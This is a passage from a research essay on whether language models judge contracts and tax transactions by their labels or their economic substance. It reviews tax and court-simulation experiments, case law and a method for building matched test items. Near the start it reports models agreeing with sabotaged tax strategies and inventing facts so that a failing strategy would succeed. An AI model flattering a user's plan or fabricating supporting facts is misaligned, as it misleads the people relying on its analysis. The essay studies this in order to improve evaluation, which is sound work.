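A tax expert would not have accepted any of the sabotaged versions as even viable. The models accepted between a third and most of them, which the researchers call agreement bias. The researchers kept rewriting the sabotaged steps until o3, Claude and Gemini all stopped calling any of them correct, so the three zeros in the last column are not a finding about the models. In early drafts of those steps, the models had invented facts that would let a failing strategy succeed.

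The models also had to fill in a step missing from a strategy, and the best ones supplied the original step in slightly more than half of 144 attempts. Two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to write whole strategies from the legal texts, the starting position and the goals. A tax expert gave full marks to 11 of o1-preview's 36 strategies and to 7 of Claude's.

None of these scores depends on whether a court would disregard a strategy under the economic substance doctrine or any other doctrine used against tax shelters. The "correct" question covers only the "information and authorities provided", and the researchers had cut the authorities down to the passages that the strategy needs. To earn full marks, a generated strategy had to work under those authorities, meet its goals and make basic commercial sense.

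This was a deliberate choice. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2022) had earlier proposed such a tool in *Shelter Check*, to warn Congress and the IRS about gaps in the law before taxpayers found them. Tax strategies cost the government money whether courts uphold them or strike them down, so the tool should flag both kinds. Human tax lawyers would then decide which ones were plausible. That division of work is sensible for finding loopholes, but it leaves the judgment about substance to the lawyers.

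One of o1-preview's strategies shows a wide gap between the two skills. It uses a common trust fund, which pools several investors' money, and a straddle, a pair of positions in which one gains what the other loses.

1. The taxpayer becomes the largest investor in the fund, with a share of, say, 80%. The straddle's two positions move by $100 each. The fund closes the losing one, and $80 of the loss goes to the taxpayer.
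2. The other investors put in more money, which shrinks the taxpayer's share to, say, 20%.
3. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning position, and only $20 of the gain goes to the taxpayer.

With these figures, the taxpayer reports a net loss of $60, although the gain and the loss canceled out and the fund lost nothing. The researchers searched for earlier descriptions of the scheme and found none. The tax expert gave it full marks. But in a later article, excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy*, the researchers call it "probably a loser in court" and say taxpayers would likely have to report it to the IRS.

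It would probably lose for the reason given in the IRS's *Common Trust Fund Straddle Tax Shelter* (2003), a notice about an older scheme that uses the same kind of fund. In that scheme, the fund sold the winning position first, for investors who didn't care about US tax, and the taxpayer then joined with an 80% share in time for the loss. The IRS disallowed the loss because the offsetting positions did not change the fund's net economic position, served no purpose besides tax and offered no reasonable prospect of profit. Blair-Stanek and his colleagues consider o1-preview's scheme fundamentally different from this one. But the IRS's objection is to the economics of offsetting positions, so it seems to apply whichever position the fund sells first.

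Courts face the same gap between wording and economics. In *Jade Trading*, a 2007 opinion published by Tax Notes, precedent let each investor omit from a tax calculation an option it had sold, which produced a paper loss of almost $15 million. The court described a tension between "technical compliance" with the tax code and the economic substance doctrine. A model given only the precedent could correctly report that the calculation works. Judging the transaction would also require checking whether anyone had really lost that amount, and recognizing that this matters under the law.

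Skill at exploiting the wording of tax law isn't evidence that a model can't recognize economic substance, though. A lawyer who designs tax shelters usually knows exactly how the government will attack them. To construct its scheme, o1-preview had to produce steps that separate the tax loss from the matching gain, which is part of what a judge would need to notice. But o1-preview wasn't asked whether a court would respect the result.

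### Telling a judge model to be formalist or substantive

Instructing a model on how to treat form and substance should help show whether it cannot see past form or just doesn't do so by default. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*. They staged Chinese civil trials with one model as the judge (Kimi-K2.5) and another as both the plaintiff and the defendant (Qwen3.5-27B). The parties presented evidence and argued, then the judge wrote a judgment. In separate runs, the researchers told the judge to be formalist, substantive, empathetic or impatient, or gave one of the parties a stronger role.

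Kimi-K2.5 also graded how closely each judgment matched the real court's. The grade covers the outcome, who was liable and for what share, the sums awarded, the legal basis and the handling of multiple claims. Each figure below is an average over 30 cases.

| Change to the simulated trial | Overall score | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | |
| Stronger plaintiff | 5.82 | +0.35 |
| Stronger defendant | 4.91 | −0.56 |
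| Empathetic judge | 4.91 | −0.56 |
| Formalist judge | 4.84 | −0.63 |
| Impatient judge | 4.66 | −0.81 |
| Substantive judge | 4.57 | −0.90 |

The substantive judge did worst. Its largest drop was on liability, from 6.17 to 5.03, while the formalist judge's was on the sums awarded, from 4.73 to 3.87. But every personality the researchers gave the judge lowered the score, and an impatient judge lost almost as much as a substantive one, so any extra instruction about character may pull the judgment away from the real one. The gap between the formalist and substantive judges is also only 0.27 points on 30 cases, with no reported margin of error. These results therefore don't show that models are unable to judge by substance when told to.

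A more basic problem is that the score doesn't show which way the verdicts moved. If the substantive judge had disregarded a sham contract that the real court enforced, its score would have fallen. The researchers did not choose cases in which form and substance conflict, so the sample may not include any.

The strength of the parties mattered about as much as the judge's instructions. Chen, Li and colleagues think a stronger plaintiff helps because it states the claims and remedies more clearly, which gives the judge a better structure to follow. Another possible explanation is that plaintiffs won most of the real cases, so any push in their favor brought the simulated judgment closer to the real one.

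### Ability and disposition

The evidence suggests that models can see past form when the rules are simple. All 13 models in the experiments on shoes, dogs and parks, from GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, took purpose into account when the case stated it. GPT-5's correct use of a legal standard in the car-accident case also supports this conclusion. The ability remains unproven for transactions, where the reader must work out the economics from the terms. The tax experiment comes closest to testing it, but it measured a different skill in models from 2024 and 2025.

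Models vary so much in how literally they interpret text that generalizing about them makes little sense. On the same 36 support cases, one model followed the literal wording about twice as often as another. Most of the models compared were small, inexpensive ones that did little or no reasoning before the verdict. Such models are the most likely to be used for screening contracts in bulk, but the largest models may behave differently.

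If labels do affect a model's verdicts, and a plain instruction removes the effect without making the model give every case the same answer, two of the competing views would each be partly right. Wording without legal weight would be changing the model's ordinary verdicts, as the second view holds, but the model could still decide by the legally relevant facts when told to. A small-business owner who asks whether her contract is a lease would get the ordinary verdict, because she is unlikely to know to add the instruction.

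## When a label or a chosen form should count

Telling a model to ignore labels should help it with the machine contract, but it would cause mistakes wherever the law gives a label weight. On the second view, a verdict that changes with the label is a fault. This assumes that the wording has no legal weight, but whether that is true depends on which law applies.

### Labels as evidence of intent

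A US company can generally deduct the interest it pays to lenders but not the dividends it pays to shareholders, so courts often have to decide whether an investment is debt or equity. In *Estate of Mixon v. United States* (1972), the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit listed thirteen factors for this decision, none of which is decisive on its own. One is the name given to the certificate, and others include a fixed repayment date, the investor's right to enforce repayment, and what the parties intended.

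A label counts as evidence because people who intend to make a loan usually call it one. It is weaker evidence when the person who chose it had something to gain. The word "Note" on a certificate is therefore weak evidence of a loan if the company deducts the interest, whereas a company that writes "Preferred Share" and gives up the deduction probably means it. A good judge would give the two labels different weight, and a model that did the same would not be making a mistake.

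### Elections and the Danielson rule

In some areas, the law lets people choose how it treats them. The US tax system normally ignores a limited liability company with a single owner and taxes the owner directly. If the owner of such a company, say a bakery, files an election form, the system treats the company as a corporation instead. The ovens, staff, debts and sales stay the same, but a model must change its answer about who owes the tax.

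In her dissent from the Tenth Circuit's federal appeals ruling in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026), Judge Allison Eid points out that the Tax Court accepted in 2004 that an owner needs no business purpose for these elections. The majority agreed that Congress can grant a tax benefit even to transactions with no economic meaning, and gave the example of a special type of export company.

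In 2010 the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation listed several choices that courts have long respected even when tax is the main or only reason for them. The National Law Review's *In Liberty Global, the Tenth Circuit Leaves Taxpayers with an Opinion* (2026) quotes the list, which includes financing a business with debt or with equity. Leases are not on the list, and the staff wrote that courts would keep analyzing them in light of all the facts.

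A taxpayer can also be bound by a label it agreed to. In *Commissioner v. Danielson* (1967), the owners of a loan company sold their shares under a contract that assigned part of the price to their promise not to compete with the buyer. Payment for such a promise is ordinary income, which the government taxed more heavily than a gain on shares. The sellers reported the whole price as a gain on shares and argued that the promise had no real economic value. The Third Circuit appeals court held them to their contract. Under what lawyers now call the Danielson rule, a party can escape the tax consequences of its agreement only with evidence that would change or void the agreement between the parties, such as proof of fraud, mistake or duress.

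Suppose an 80-year-old sells her shop for $1 million, and the contract assigns $300,000 of that to her promise not to open another. She was never going to open another, so the promise is worth almost nothing. In courts that follow the Danielson rule, she still owes ordinary income tax on the $300,000. Some other courts would let her show the promise's real value, but only with "strong proof". The rule does not bind the government, so the IRS could challenge the stated amount if the contract had undervalued a promise that mattered. A model's answer should therefore depend on who is challenging the label and which court will hear the case.

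### The Duke of Westminster's gardener

British courts once gave form much more weight throughout tax law. The Duke of Westminster could not deduct his household staff's wages from his taxable income, but he could deduct yearly payments owed under a deed. He signed deeds promising his gardener and other servants weekly sums for a number of years, whether or not they kept working for him. They also received a letter saying that they could still claim full wages for future work, but that he expected them to accept the deed money plus any top-up needed to match their old pay.

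In *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster*, decided in 1935 and reported in 1936, the House of Lords ruled for the Duke by four to one. The majority held that the payments were not wages merely because they served the same purpose. Lord Tomlin rejected the idea that a court could ignore the parties' legal rights in favor of the arrangement's supposed substance.

The deeds did more than rename the wages, although the case is often cited as a victory for labels. A gardener who quit would still have had a right to his weekly sum. The Lords gave effect to a legal structure that created real rights, even though nobody expected those rights to change the working arrangement in practice.

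Only a few months earlier, the US Supreme Court had decided *Gregory* and reached the opposite result on an equally real structure. British law later moved closer to the American position. In *Ramsay* (1981), the House of Lords allowed courts to consider a planned series of steps as a whole, and Parliament enacted a general anti-abuse rule in 2013. A model trained on British tax opinions from the 1950s would give form far too much weight today, though the same weight would have been correct then.

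### Worker status in Britain and Australia

In *Massey v Crown Life Insurance* (1978), a branch manager had asked to become self-employed, for tax reasons, and then claimed an employee's protection when the company dismissed him. The English Court of Appeal held him to his choice. Lord Denning reasoned that where a relationship could be either employment or self-employment, the label the parties had agreed on could settle which it was. The law on worker status has changed since then.

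*Uber BV v Aslam* (2021) left much less room for that. Uber's written terms described it as a booking agent for drivers who made their own contracts with passengers. The UK Supreme Court held that the drivers were "workers", a status between employee and self-employed that carries a right to the minimum wage and paid holiday. Lord Leggatt reasoned that these rights come from statute, so a court should not start from a contract that the stronger party wrote. Otherwise a company could use the contract's wording to avoid a law meant to restrain it. The court relied instead on what Uber did, such as setting the fares and logging drivers out of the app if they turned down too many trips.

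The High Court of Australia took a different approach a year later. In *Construction, Forestry, Maritime, Mining and Energy Union v Personnel Contracting* (2022), a labour-hire company had signed up a British backpacker as a "self-employed contractor" and sent him to work on building sites. A majority held that if the parties have put their whole agreement into a valid written contract, courts should decide the worker's status from the rights and duties in that contract, not from the parties' later conduct. The backpacker still won, because the judges disregarded the word "contractor" and relied on the company's contractual right to tell him where and for whom to work.

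On the same day, the court decided *ZG Operations v Jamsek*, about two truck drivers who had worked for one business for almost forty years. In the 1980s, the business stopped employing them and offered to keep them on only if they bought their trucks and became contractors. They formed partnerships with their wives, and the partnerships signed the contracts. The court held that the drivers were not employees. It again gave no special weight to the label, but it did give weight to the partnership structure.

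Australia's Parliament then reversed the approach. Section 15AA of the Fair Work Act, in force since August 26, 2024, requires courts to determine the real substance and practical reality of the relationship, including how the parties carry out the contract. Workers who earn above a set threshold can opt out and return to the 2022 approach. The change covers only that Act, so the 2022 approach can still apply to the same person under other statutes.

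For example, a courier's contract might call her a contractor and let her refuse any job, even though the firm drops every courier who refuses one. The table shows how these laws treat each part of her contract.

| Law | The word "contractor" | The written right to refuse jobs |
|---|---|---|
| UK, after *Uber* (2021) | Little or no weight | Little weight if the firm does not honor it |
| Australia, after *Personnel Contracting* (2022) | Little or no weight | Full weight, unless the clause is a sham or the parties have changed the contract |
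| Australia, Fair Work Act since August 2024 | Little weight | Considered together with the firm's practice |

Replacing "contractor" with "employee" throughout the courier's contract should have almost no effect on the verdict under any of these laws. But deleting her right to refuse jobs could properly change the verdict under the 2022 approach, even if her working day stayed the same.

### The dispute over when US courts may look past form

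The US economic substance doctrine has disputed limits, although it seems to put substance first everywhere. Section 7701(o) applies its two requirements only to a transaction to which the doctrine is "relevant". The section doesn't define that word, and courts must decide relevance as if the section had never existed.

*Liberty Global* turned on this word. Over four days in December 2018, an American telecommunications group carried out a plan called Project Soy:

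1. Three steps inside the group created $4.8 billion of artificial earnings at a Belgian company it controlled. One of the steps changed an operating company's legal form so that US tax law would stop ignoring it and treat it as a corporation.
2. An affiliate then sold its stake in the Belgian company to the group's British parent, for a gain of $2.4 billion.
3. US law treated that gain as a dividend, up to the amount of the company's earnings, and allowed a deduction for such dividends. The artificial earnings themselves would normally have been taxable, but only if the company still had a US shareholder on the last day of its tax year. After the sale it had none.

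Liberty Global sued for a refund of nearly $110 million. It admitted that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and had no substantial purpose besides tax. Its only argument against the doctrine was that it was not relevant, because the plan complied with the tax code and consisted of ordinary business steps.

The Tenth Circuit ruled against the taxpayer by two to one in April 2026. The majority called the dispute over a separate relevance test "a red herring". It said the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend, and that a company can't avoid the doctrine by building a scheme out of ordinary steps. The majority left open whether the doctrine would apply to such a step on its own.

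Five months earlier, in *Patel v. Commissioner*, a unanimous U.S. Tax Court had given the word "relevant" more weight. A doctor's businesses had paid just over $4.5 million in premiums to two small insurance companies he had founded, while keeping commercial insurance that cost between about $68,000 and $106,000 a year. The court held that a judge must first decide whether the doctrine is relevant, as a separate question from its two requirements. It found the doctrine relevant because courts had long applied it to similar insurance arrangements, and it ruled against the doctor.

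One of the industry groups that supported Liberty Global counted four competing standards, according to Mondaq's *Amici Rally Behind Liberty Global* (2026).

| Source of the standard | When the doctrine is relevant |
|---|---|
| Trial court in *Liberty Global* | Whenever the transaction lacks economic substance, with no separate first step |
| Tenth Circuit majority | At least when the taxpayer seeks a benefit that Congress did not intend |
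| Judge Eid's dissent | Only when the provision granting the benefit depends on economic reality or the taxpayer's motive |
| Tax Court in *Patel* | When earlier courts applied the doctrine in comparable cases |

Judge Eid's standard would not have changed the result in *Gregory*. She reads that case as a dispute over whether Gregory's steps met the statutory term "reorganization," which she takes to depend on economic reality. She contrasts it with *Cottage Savings* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let a taxpayer deduct a loss from a sale made to reduce its taxes, even though the sale barely changed its economic position.

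In *Otay Project LP v. Commissioner*, decided in February 2026, the Tax Court denied a real-estate partnership a deduction of more than $700 million. KPMG's *Partnership deduction disallowed because section 743(b) basis adjustment incorrectly calculated* (2026) explains that the court did so partly because the partnership had miscalculated the deduction and partly because the transactions lacked economic substance. The partnership had argued that the economic substance doctrine doesn't reach benefits that follow from a detailed set of statutory rules. The court rejected this argument but did not define when the doctrine is relevant, according to Miller & Chevalier, a law firm that had filed a brief supporting Liberty Global.

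In August 2026 the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global*, with three of its twelve judges dissenting, so the courts remain divided on the test. The Tax Court generally follows the appeals court that would hear a taxpayer's appeal, so two companies in different states could do the same deal and face different standards. Baker McKenzie (2026), another firm that filed a brief in the case, complains that the three decisions are turning a narrow doctrine into a general rule against tax avoidance. The IRS may test the limits further. Preng and colleagues report that in a pending case, *Harty*, it is seeking a 40% penalty over a taxpayer's use of a default election in the tax code.

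Nobody in *Liberty Global* disputed that the first three steps were economically empty, yet one of the three judges would still have ruled for the company. If a model reached her conclusion, a tester couldn't infer that it had mistaken the deal's form for its substance. The model might have applied her reading of section 7701(o), which would be an error in a Colorado court today but remains arguable elsewhere.

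### One investment under two laws

Debt and equity provide a case in which a label should have different effects even though the facts are identical. An investor gives a small company $1 million. The company must repay the full amount after eight years, however well or badly it does, but pays a yearly return only out of profits. The investor sits on the board, and no bank would have lent on these terms. Two versions of the document have identical clauses, but one is titled "Note" and the other "Participation Certificate".

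Division 974 of Australia's Income Tax Assessment Act 1997 sets a test for this. The test is whether the company has an effectively unconditional obligation to return at least as much as it received. For terms of up to ten years, it compares the amounts without adjusting for the time value of money. The company receives $1 million and must return $1 million, so the investment is debt under either title and the correct label effect is zero.

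A US court that follows *Mixon* has to weigh conflicting factors. The repayment date and the right to enforce repayment point to debt, while the dependence on profits, the board seat and the fact that no bank was willing to lend point to equity. The instrument's name is also one of the factors, so "Note" could properly tip a close case towards debt and "Participation Certificate" could tip it towards equity. The correct label effect across such cases is therefore above zero.

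The name of a document should still have only a small effect on the verdict. If the company never had to repay the money and the investor could only share in profits, calling the document a "Note" should not turn it into debt. *Mixon* gives the name no fixed weight, so a tester can't say exactly how many verdicts should change when the name does. But those changes should occur in close cases, and a model that follows the name in clear cases gives it too much weight.

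A label should therefore change a model's verdict only as far as the governing law allows. A model is wrong if it lets the title affect the Australian answer, and also if it ignores a bakery owner's valid election on the grounds that nothing about the bakery has changed.

It also suggests a better way to tell the first two views apart than changing titles alone. If a model decides by the legally relevant facts, the label should affect its verdict on the $1 million investment when the question specifies *Mixon*, but not when it specifies Australian law. If the model reacts only to wording, the label should have about the same effect under both. In earlier experiments that changed only the governing law, GPT-5 adjusted its verdicts but smaller models often did not.

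Ordinary users make this harder because they rarely say which law applies. Someone who asks whether her courier is a contractor may not mention where the courier works or in which year, and in Australia both can affect the answer. A model that answers without asking has to assume some law, and may then give the contract's wording more or less weight than the applicable law does.

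## How to build matched cases with the economics held fixed

A tester can settle which law applies by naming it in the question. Writing two contracts that differ only in the feature being tested is harder. A writer who changes the title from "Lease" to "Secured Loan" may also change "rent" to "interest" further down, or drop the clause on returning the leased machine. If the model's verdict then changes, the tester can't tell which edit caused the change.

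Five steps keep the economics fixed:

1. Choose a legal test that gives a firm answer on the facts.
2. Write the economics as a table of payments, risks, control and end-of-term rights.
3. Write the contract from the table.
4. Change one thing at a time.
5. Have lawyers classify each version without knowing what the testers changed.

### A legal test with a firm answer

The bright-line lease test suits this purpose. CALI's *Official Comments to Article 1*, a copy of the official commentary on the Uniform Commercial Code, describes the test's conditions as tests that "focus on economics, not the intent of the parties". According to the commentary, the drafters stopped referring to intent because courts looking for it had relied on facts such as the lessor's lack of storage space, which were just as consistent with a true lease. Testers can add or remove such facts, and the model's answer should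 not change.

It is hard to argue that a one-dollar purchase option is more than nominal. The law firm Severson & Werson quotes an Iowa ruling on the "lease" of a beverage cart. The court held that $1 is nominal without asking whether buying the cart made economic sense, and it rejected the lessor's argument that the parties' intent should control.

A contract that meets the test's conditions creates a security interest, but one that doesn't meet them is not automatically a lease, because the court then looks at all the facts. The version meant to be a lease must therefore be a clear case. An option to buy the machine for $15,000 when it will be worth $30,000 would make a poor item, since CALI's commentary leaves prices between nominal and market value to the facts of each case. A safer version has no purchase option, and the lessee returns the machine with half its useful life left.

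### The economics as a table

*Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025), which simulates tax planning within a group of companies, reduces every transaction to an identifier, a time, a sender, a receiver and an amount. This record contains no labels, but it would hardly help with the machine contract, because both versions produce sixty identical payments and then differ by only one dollar. The important difference is a right that the customer holds from the first day but can't use until the last, so the table needs rows for rights and risks as well as payments.

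| | One-dollar option | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the machine today | $100,000 | Same |
| Payments | $2,000 a month for 60 months | Same |
| Customer's right to cancel | None | Same |
| Loss, insurance and maintenance | Customer bears them | Same |
| Control during the term | Customer uses the machine but may not sell it | Same |
| Useful life | Ten years | Same |
| Expected value after five years | $30,000 | Same |
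| End of the term | Customer may buy for $1, or else returns the machine | Customer returns the machine and may not buy it or renew |
| Who gains or loses if used machines change in price | Customer | Manufacturer |

The last row follows from the one above it, so only one term of the contract differs. The payments can stay the same, since section 1-203 allows the payments under a true lease to cover the machine's full price.

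But the second version is a bad deal for the customer. A manufacturer that expected to get back a $30,000 machine and wanted the same 7.4% return would charge only about $1,585 a month. Testers could add a third version with that rent. If a model answers "lease" at $1,585 but "security interest" at $2,000, it is giving the size of the rent more weight than it has under section 1-203.

### From table to text

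Each row becomes a clause. The clauses refer to "the Manufacturer", "the Customer" and "the monthly payment", because "lessor", "borrower" and "rent" are labels too. Only the end-of-term clause differs between the two versions:

- "After the sixtieth payment, the Customer may buy the Machine for $1. Otherwise the Customer must return it."
- "After the sixtieth payment, the Customer must return the Machine. The Customer has no right to buy it or to extend the term."

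Testers can now change the title without affecting anything else. Replacing "Manufacturer" with "Lessor" or "Lender" throughout the document is a stronger edit, and they should test it separately, because a model's answer might change when forty words in the body are replaced but not when one word in the heading is.

For their sentencing experiment, Hu and colleagues used real judgments instead of a template. They found the sentences that stated the relevant fact, edited only those, and sent each version in a separate query so the model could not compare them. Real documents read more naturally, but they contain many details that nobody has checked for legal relevance. Chen and colleagues tagged each edit with whether it should change the answer and which part of the legal reasoning it targets. With both tags, a tester can see whether a model fails on titles in particular or on harmless edits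 in general.

### The twelve versions of the machine contract

Combining two titles, three speakers and two sets of economics gives twelve versions. According to Leasing News, disputes over such contracts often start when the customer claims that the "lease" is only a security interest. So in this test, the manufacturer's lawyer wants the contract to be classified as a lease, and the customer's lawyer wants it classified as a security interest.

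The prompt should call the two lawyers the manufacturer's lawyer and the customer's lawyer, because a user who says he acts for "the lessor" has already classified the contract. Each lawyer adds one sentence, such as "I act for the manufacturer, and we need this to be a lease," while the neutral speaker adds nothing. All three ask whether the agreement creates a lease or a security interest under New York's Uniform Commercial Code, and the testers vary the order of the two options.

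| Economics | Title | Neutral speaker | Manufacturer's lawyer | Customer's lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dollar option | Lease | Security interest | Security interest | Security interest |
| One-dollar option | Secured Loan | Security interest | Security interest | Security interest |
| Return | Lease | Lease | Lease | Lease |
| Return | Secured Loan | Lease | Lease | Lease |

A model that always follows the title gets six of the twelve cells right, as does one that always answers "security interest". A model that can apply the law correctly but always gives a lawyer the answer the lawyer wants gets eight, because it is right in the four neutral cells and half of the others. Each model also makes a different pattern of errors. The one that follows the title is wrong on every one-dollar contract titled "Lease" and every contract titled "Secured Loan" under which the machine is returned.

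Section 1-203 covers transactions "in the form of a lease", so it may not settle the "Secured Loan" rows by itself. The verdicts in the grid also rely on the definitions in CALI's commentary. A security interest is an interest in goods that secures payment of an obligation, which is what the manufacturer holds when the customer can keep the machine for a dollar. A lease transfers the right to possess and use goods for a term in return for payment, which describes the version in which the customer returns the machine.

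The bottom row is still the least certain, because a lawyer might reasonably ask why anyone would call such a contract a loan and whether the parties left something out. If the reviewing lawyers hesitate, testers could use a vaguer title, such as "Equipment Finance Agreement", in both of these rows.

### Keeping new facts out of the advocacy

A sentence stating whom the user represents adds no facts about the machine, but real lawyers write more than that, and a longer statement can add some. For example, in the version where the customer returns the machine, the customer's lawyer might add that it "will be worn out by then". If that is true, the five-year term covers the machine's whole economic life, and the correct verdict changes to "security interest". A tester who missed the addition would mark that verdict wrong.

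*JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) describes a method that helps catch such additions. It uses 160 scenarios in which a model summarizes six facts, three favorable and three unfavorable, for someone facing a decision, such as a family choosing a health plan. The model writes one summary as a neutral assistant and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as raising enrollment. The facts and their order stay the same.

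The researchers number the facts and split each summary into sentences. A second model then lists the facts that each sentence states or clearly paraphrases. One summary described the $8,900 annual limit on the family's costs as "just $8,900", which makes the limit sound low but adds no fact. It also claimed that covering outside doctors only in emergencies kept premiums low, although none of the six facts mentioned premiums.

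That claim appeared in a sentence that also stated one of the six facts correctly, so checking only that every sentence matched some fact would have missed it. For the machine contract, testers should therefore split each lawyer's statement into single claims and match every claim to a row of the table. Giannouris and colleagues acknowledge that their score for slanted wording cannot by itself show that a statement contains unsupported additions.

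| Row of the table | Manufacturer's lawyer | Customer's lawyer | Claim to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the term | "The customer is free to buy the machine or hand it back." | "One more dollar and the machine is the customer's." | "The customer never wanted to keep it." |
| Right to cancel | "The customer agreed to a fixed five-year term." | "The customer has to pay all $120,000, whatever happens." | "The manufacturer has let other customers cancel." |
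| Control during the term | "The customer may not sell the machine." | "Only the customer uses the machine." | "The manufacturer still owns the machine." |

The last claim to remove is the lawyer's assertion about who owns the machine. Ownership is exactly what the parties dispute, so the assertion is a legal conclusion rather than a new fact.

The automatic matching is good, but not accurate enough to use alone. Auditors checking by hand agreed with 587 of its 600 decisions, but in most of those the fact was plainly absent. Of the 65 cases in which the auditors found a fact in a sentence, the model missed 11. For a lease test, a missed match is the safer kind of mistake, because it only means that a person has to check a harmless claim. The auditors also found two false matches, which are more serious because they could leave an invented claim undetected.

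*JANUS* also shows how hard it is to change only one thing. Its neutral instructions told the model to use only the facts provided, but the instructions with a goal left this out. The missing sentence may partly explain the claim about premiums, and Giannouris and colleagues separately tested the effect of removing it. A tester who has a model draft the lawyers' statements should give it the same instruction about facts for both sides.

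A statement can also be too mild. Across twelve model set-ups, giving the model a goal mainly changed the order and wording of the facts, while the share of unfavorable facts it included fell only from 99.6% to 98.5%. On legal scenarios, most models hardly slanted their summaries. If a model's draft for the manufacturer reads like its draft for the customer, a stable verdict is not evidence of resistance to advocacy. Readers who haven't been told which side a statement supports should therefore try to identify the side. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on their simulated clients, and annotators recognized the intended style in 96.9% of anonymized excerpts.

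### The lawyers' check

The final step can follow *CrossLex* (2026), a set of legal questions covering several jurisdictions. *CrossLex* first kept only questions on which several language models agreed. Because models can agree on a wrong answer, two legally trained reviewers then independently checked each question and could accept, revise or reject it. They settled disagreements by going back to the official legal sources. This process left 6,149 questions.

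Each lawyer should read only one version of a matched contract. A lawyer who sees both versions side by side will notice that only the title has changed and guess that the answer should stay the same. The lawyers will still see the contract's title, but they don't need to know that the testers are varying titles.

Without the speakers, the machine item has four versions, so it takes eight lawyers to give each version two readers. The same eight can check further items, reading a different version each time. They should be allowed to answer "it depends" and say what it depends on. If an item often gets this answer, it isn't settled enough to use in the test.

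Titles may sway lawyers too. If readers of the "Lease" version disagree with readers of the "Secured Loan" version, another lawyer should decide whether the governing law gives the title any weight, and then classify the contract with the title hidden. A separate group can compare the advocates' statements with the table. Even simple material needs this kind of review. Researchers had to amend 6.7% of the unfavorable facts and 1.7% of the favorable facts that GPT-5.5 drafted for *JANUS*.

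### Changing the legal structure

Changing a contract's legal structure, unlike changing its title or the speaker, changes the parties' rights. Suppose the customer must take ownership of a machine after five years instead of having an option to buy it for one dollar. The contract still creates a security interest, but the economics differ slightly because a customer with an option could refuse a machine that had become a liability. Most structural changes leave a small difference like this, and the tester then has to argue that it doesn't matter.

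Share options provide an exactly matched case. A put option gives its holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, and a call option gives the right to buy one at a fixed price. A zero-coupon bond pays one fixed sum on one date. Knoll (2008), in *The Ancient Roots of Modern Financial Innovation*, explains put-call parity, the rule that a share plus a put pays the same as a bond plus a call. If the bond pays $100 and both options have an exercise price of $100, each pair is worth either $100 or the share price on the final date, whichever is greater.

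| | Share ends at $80 | Share ends at $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Share | $80 | $130 |
| Put | $20 | $0 |
| **Share plus put** | **$100** | **$130** |
| Bond | $100 | $100 |
| Call | $0 | $30 |
| **Bond plus call** | **$100** | **$130** |

The same holds at every price. If $S_T$ is the share price on the final date and $E$ is the exercise price, then

$$S_T + \max(E - S_T,\,0) = E + \max(S_T - E,\,0)$$

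Both sides equal whichever is larger, $S_T$ or $E$. The result assumes that:

- the two options have the same exercise price, equal to what the bond pays;
- the options and the bond end on the same date, and nobody can exercise an option earlier;
- the share pays no dividends;
- everybody pays what they owe.

Because the payoffs match, the two packages should also cost the same today. In Knoll's example, the share costs $80, the put $25 and the call $15. The share and put cost $105, so the call and bond must also cost $105, which makes the bond's price $90. If the bond sold for $92, a trader could sell it short, buy the share and put for $105, sell the call for $15, and keep $2 without risk.

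That last combination is economically a loan. Someone who buys the share and the put and sells the call pays $90 today and receives $100 later, whatever happens to the share. If the $100 comes a year later, the interest is about 11%, although no document mentions a loan. According to a legend that Knoll quotes from a finance textbook, the nineteenth-century businessman Russell Sage used such trades to charge more interest than state law allowed, and bank examiners did not recognize them as loans.

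A loan combined with options can also reproduce the payoff of owning shares. *Can Insider Trading Be Committed Without Trading?* (Geronimo, 2018) describes an insider who lends a dealer 100 million Philippine pesos at 5% instead of buying shares worth that amount. The insider gets a call on the shares and gives the dealer a put, both at 105 million pesos. If the shares rise to 150 million, the insider collects 105 million on the loan and 45 million on the call, the same as the shares would be worth. If they fall to 80 million, the put costs him 25 million and leaves him with 80 million. Geronimo argues that this arrangement escapes a Philippine law that forbids insiders to buy or sell shares.

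We can also describe the machine contract in terms of options. The one-dollar option is in effect a call on the machine that the manufacturer has sold to the customer, so the manufacturer's stake at the end of the term can't be worth more than a dollar. Without the option, the manufacturer's stake is the whole machine, which it expects to be worth $30,000.

### Where the equivalence breaks

Put-call parity holds cash flows fixed, but a court may care about other things, such as who controls the company. In Geronimo's scheme, whoever holds the shares keeps the rights of a stockholder, which normally include the vote. The insider bears the same gains and losses as an owner but lacks those rights. The two positions are therefore equivalent under a rule about risk but not under a rule about control.

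Insolvency matters because parity assumes that everyone pays what they owe. Suppose the share ends at $130, but the firm that issued the bond and both options is bankrupt and pays nothing. An investor with the share and the put still has a share worth $130, while an investor with the bond and the call has nothing. In practice creditors usually recover something, but they can end up far worse off than an owner.

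Tax can make the cash flows of the two packages differ even when nobody defaults. *Regulatory Arbitrage Using Put-Call Parity* (2005) points out that the law sometimes treats economically equivalent holdings differently because they consist of different instruments. Knoll (2002), in *Put-Call Parity and the Law*, argues that parity undermines tax law's distinction between owners and others with an interest in an asset. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that ordinary trading pushes equivalent transactions towards one price, but that two prices persist where regulation makes one of the transactions more expensive. Testers should therefore compare cash flows before tax, because after-tax figures would already include the legal answer that the model has to give.

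These packages are therefore a good test of whether a model can recognize equal economics, but its verdicts on them are harder to interpret, because a model that taxes a bondholder and a shareholder differently may simply be applying the law. Testers can settle which verdict is correct by writing the rule themselves, such as "Treat as a loan any arrangement that returns a fixed sum on a fixed date, whatever happens to the price of an asset." Under this rule, Sage's trades and an ordinary bond must receive the same verdict.

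### Other ways an item can mislead

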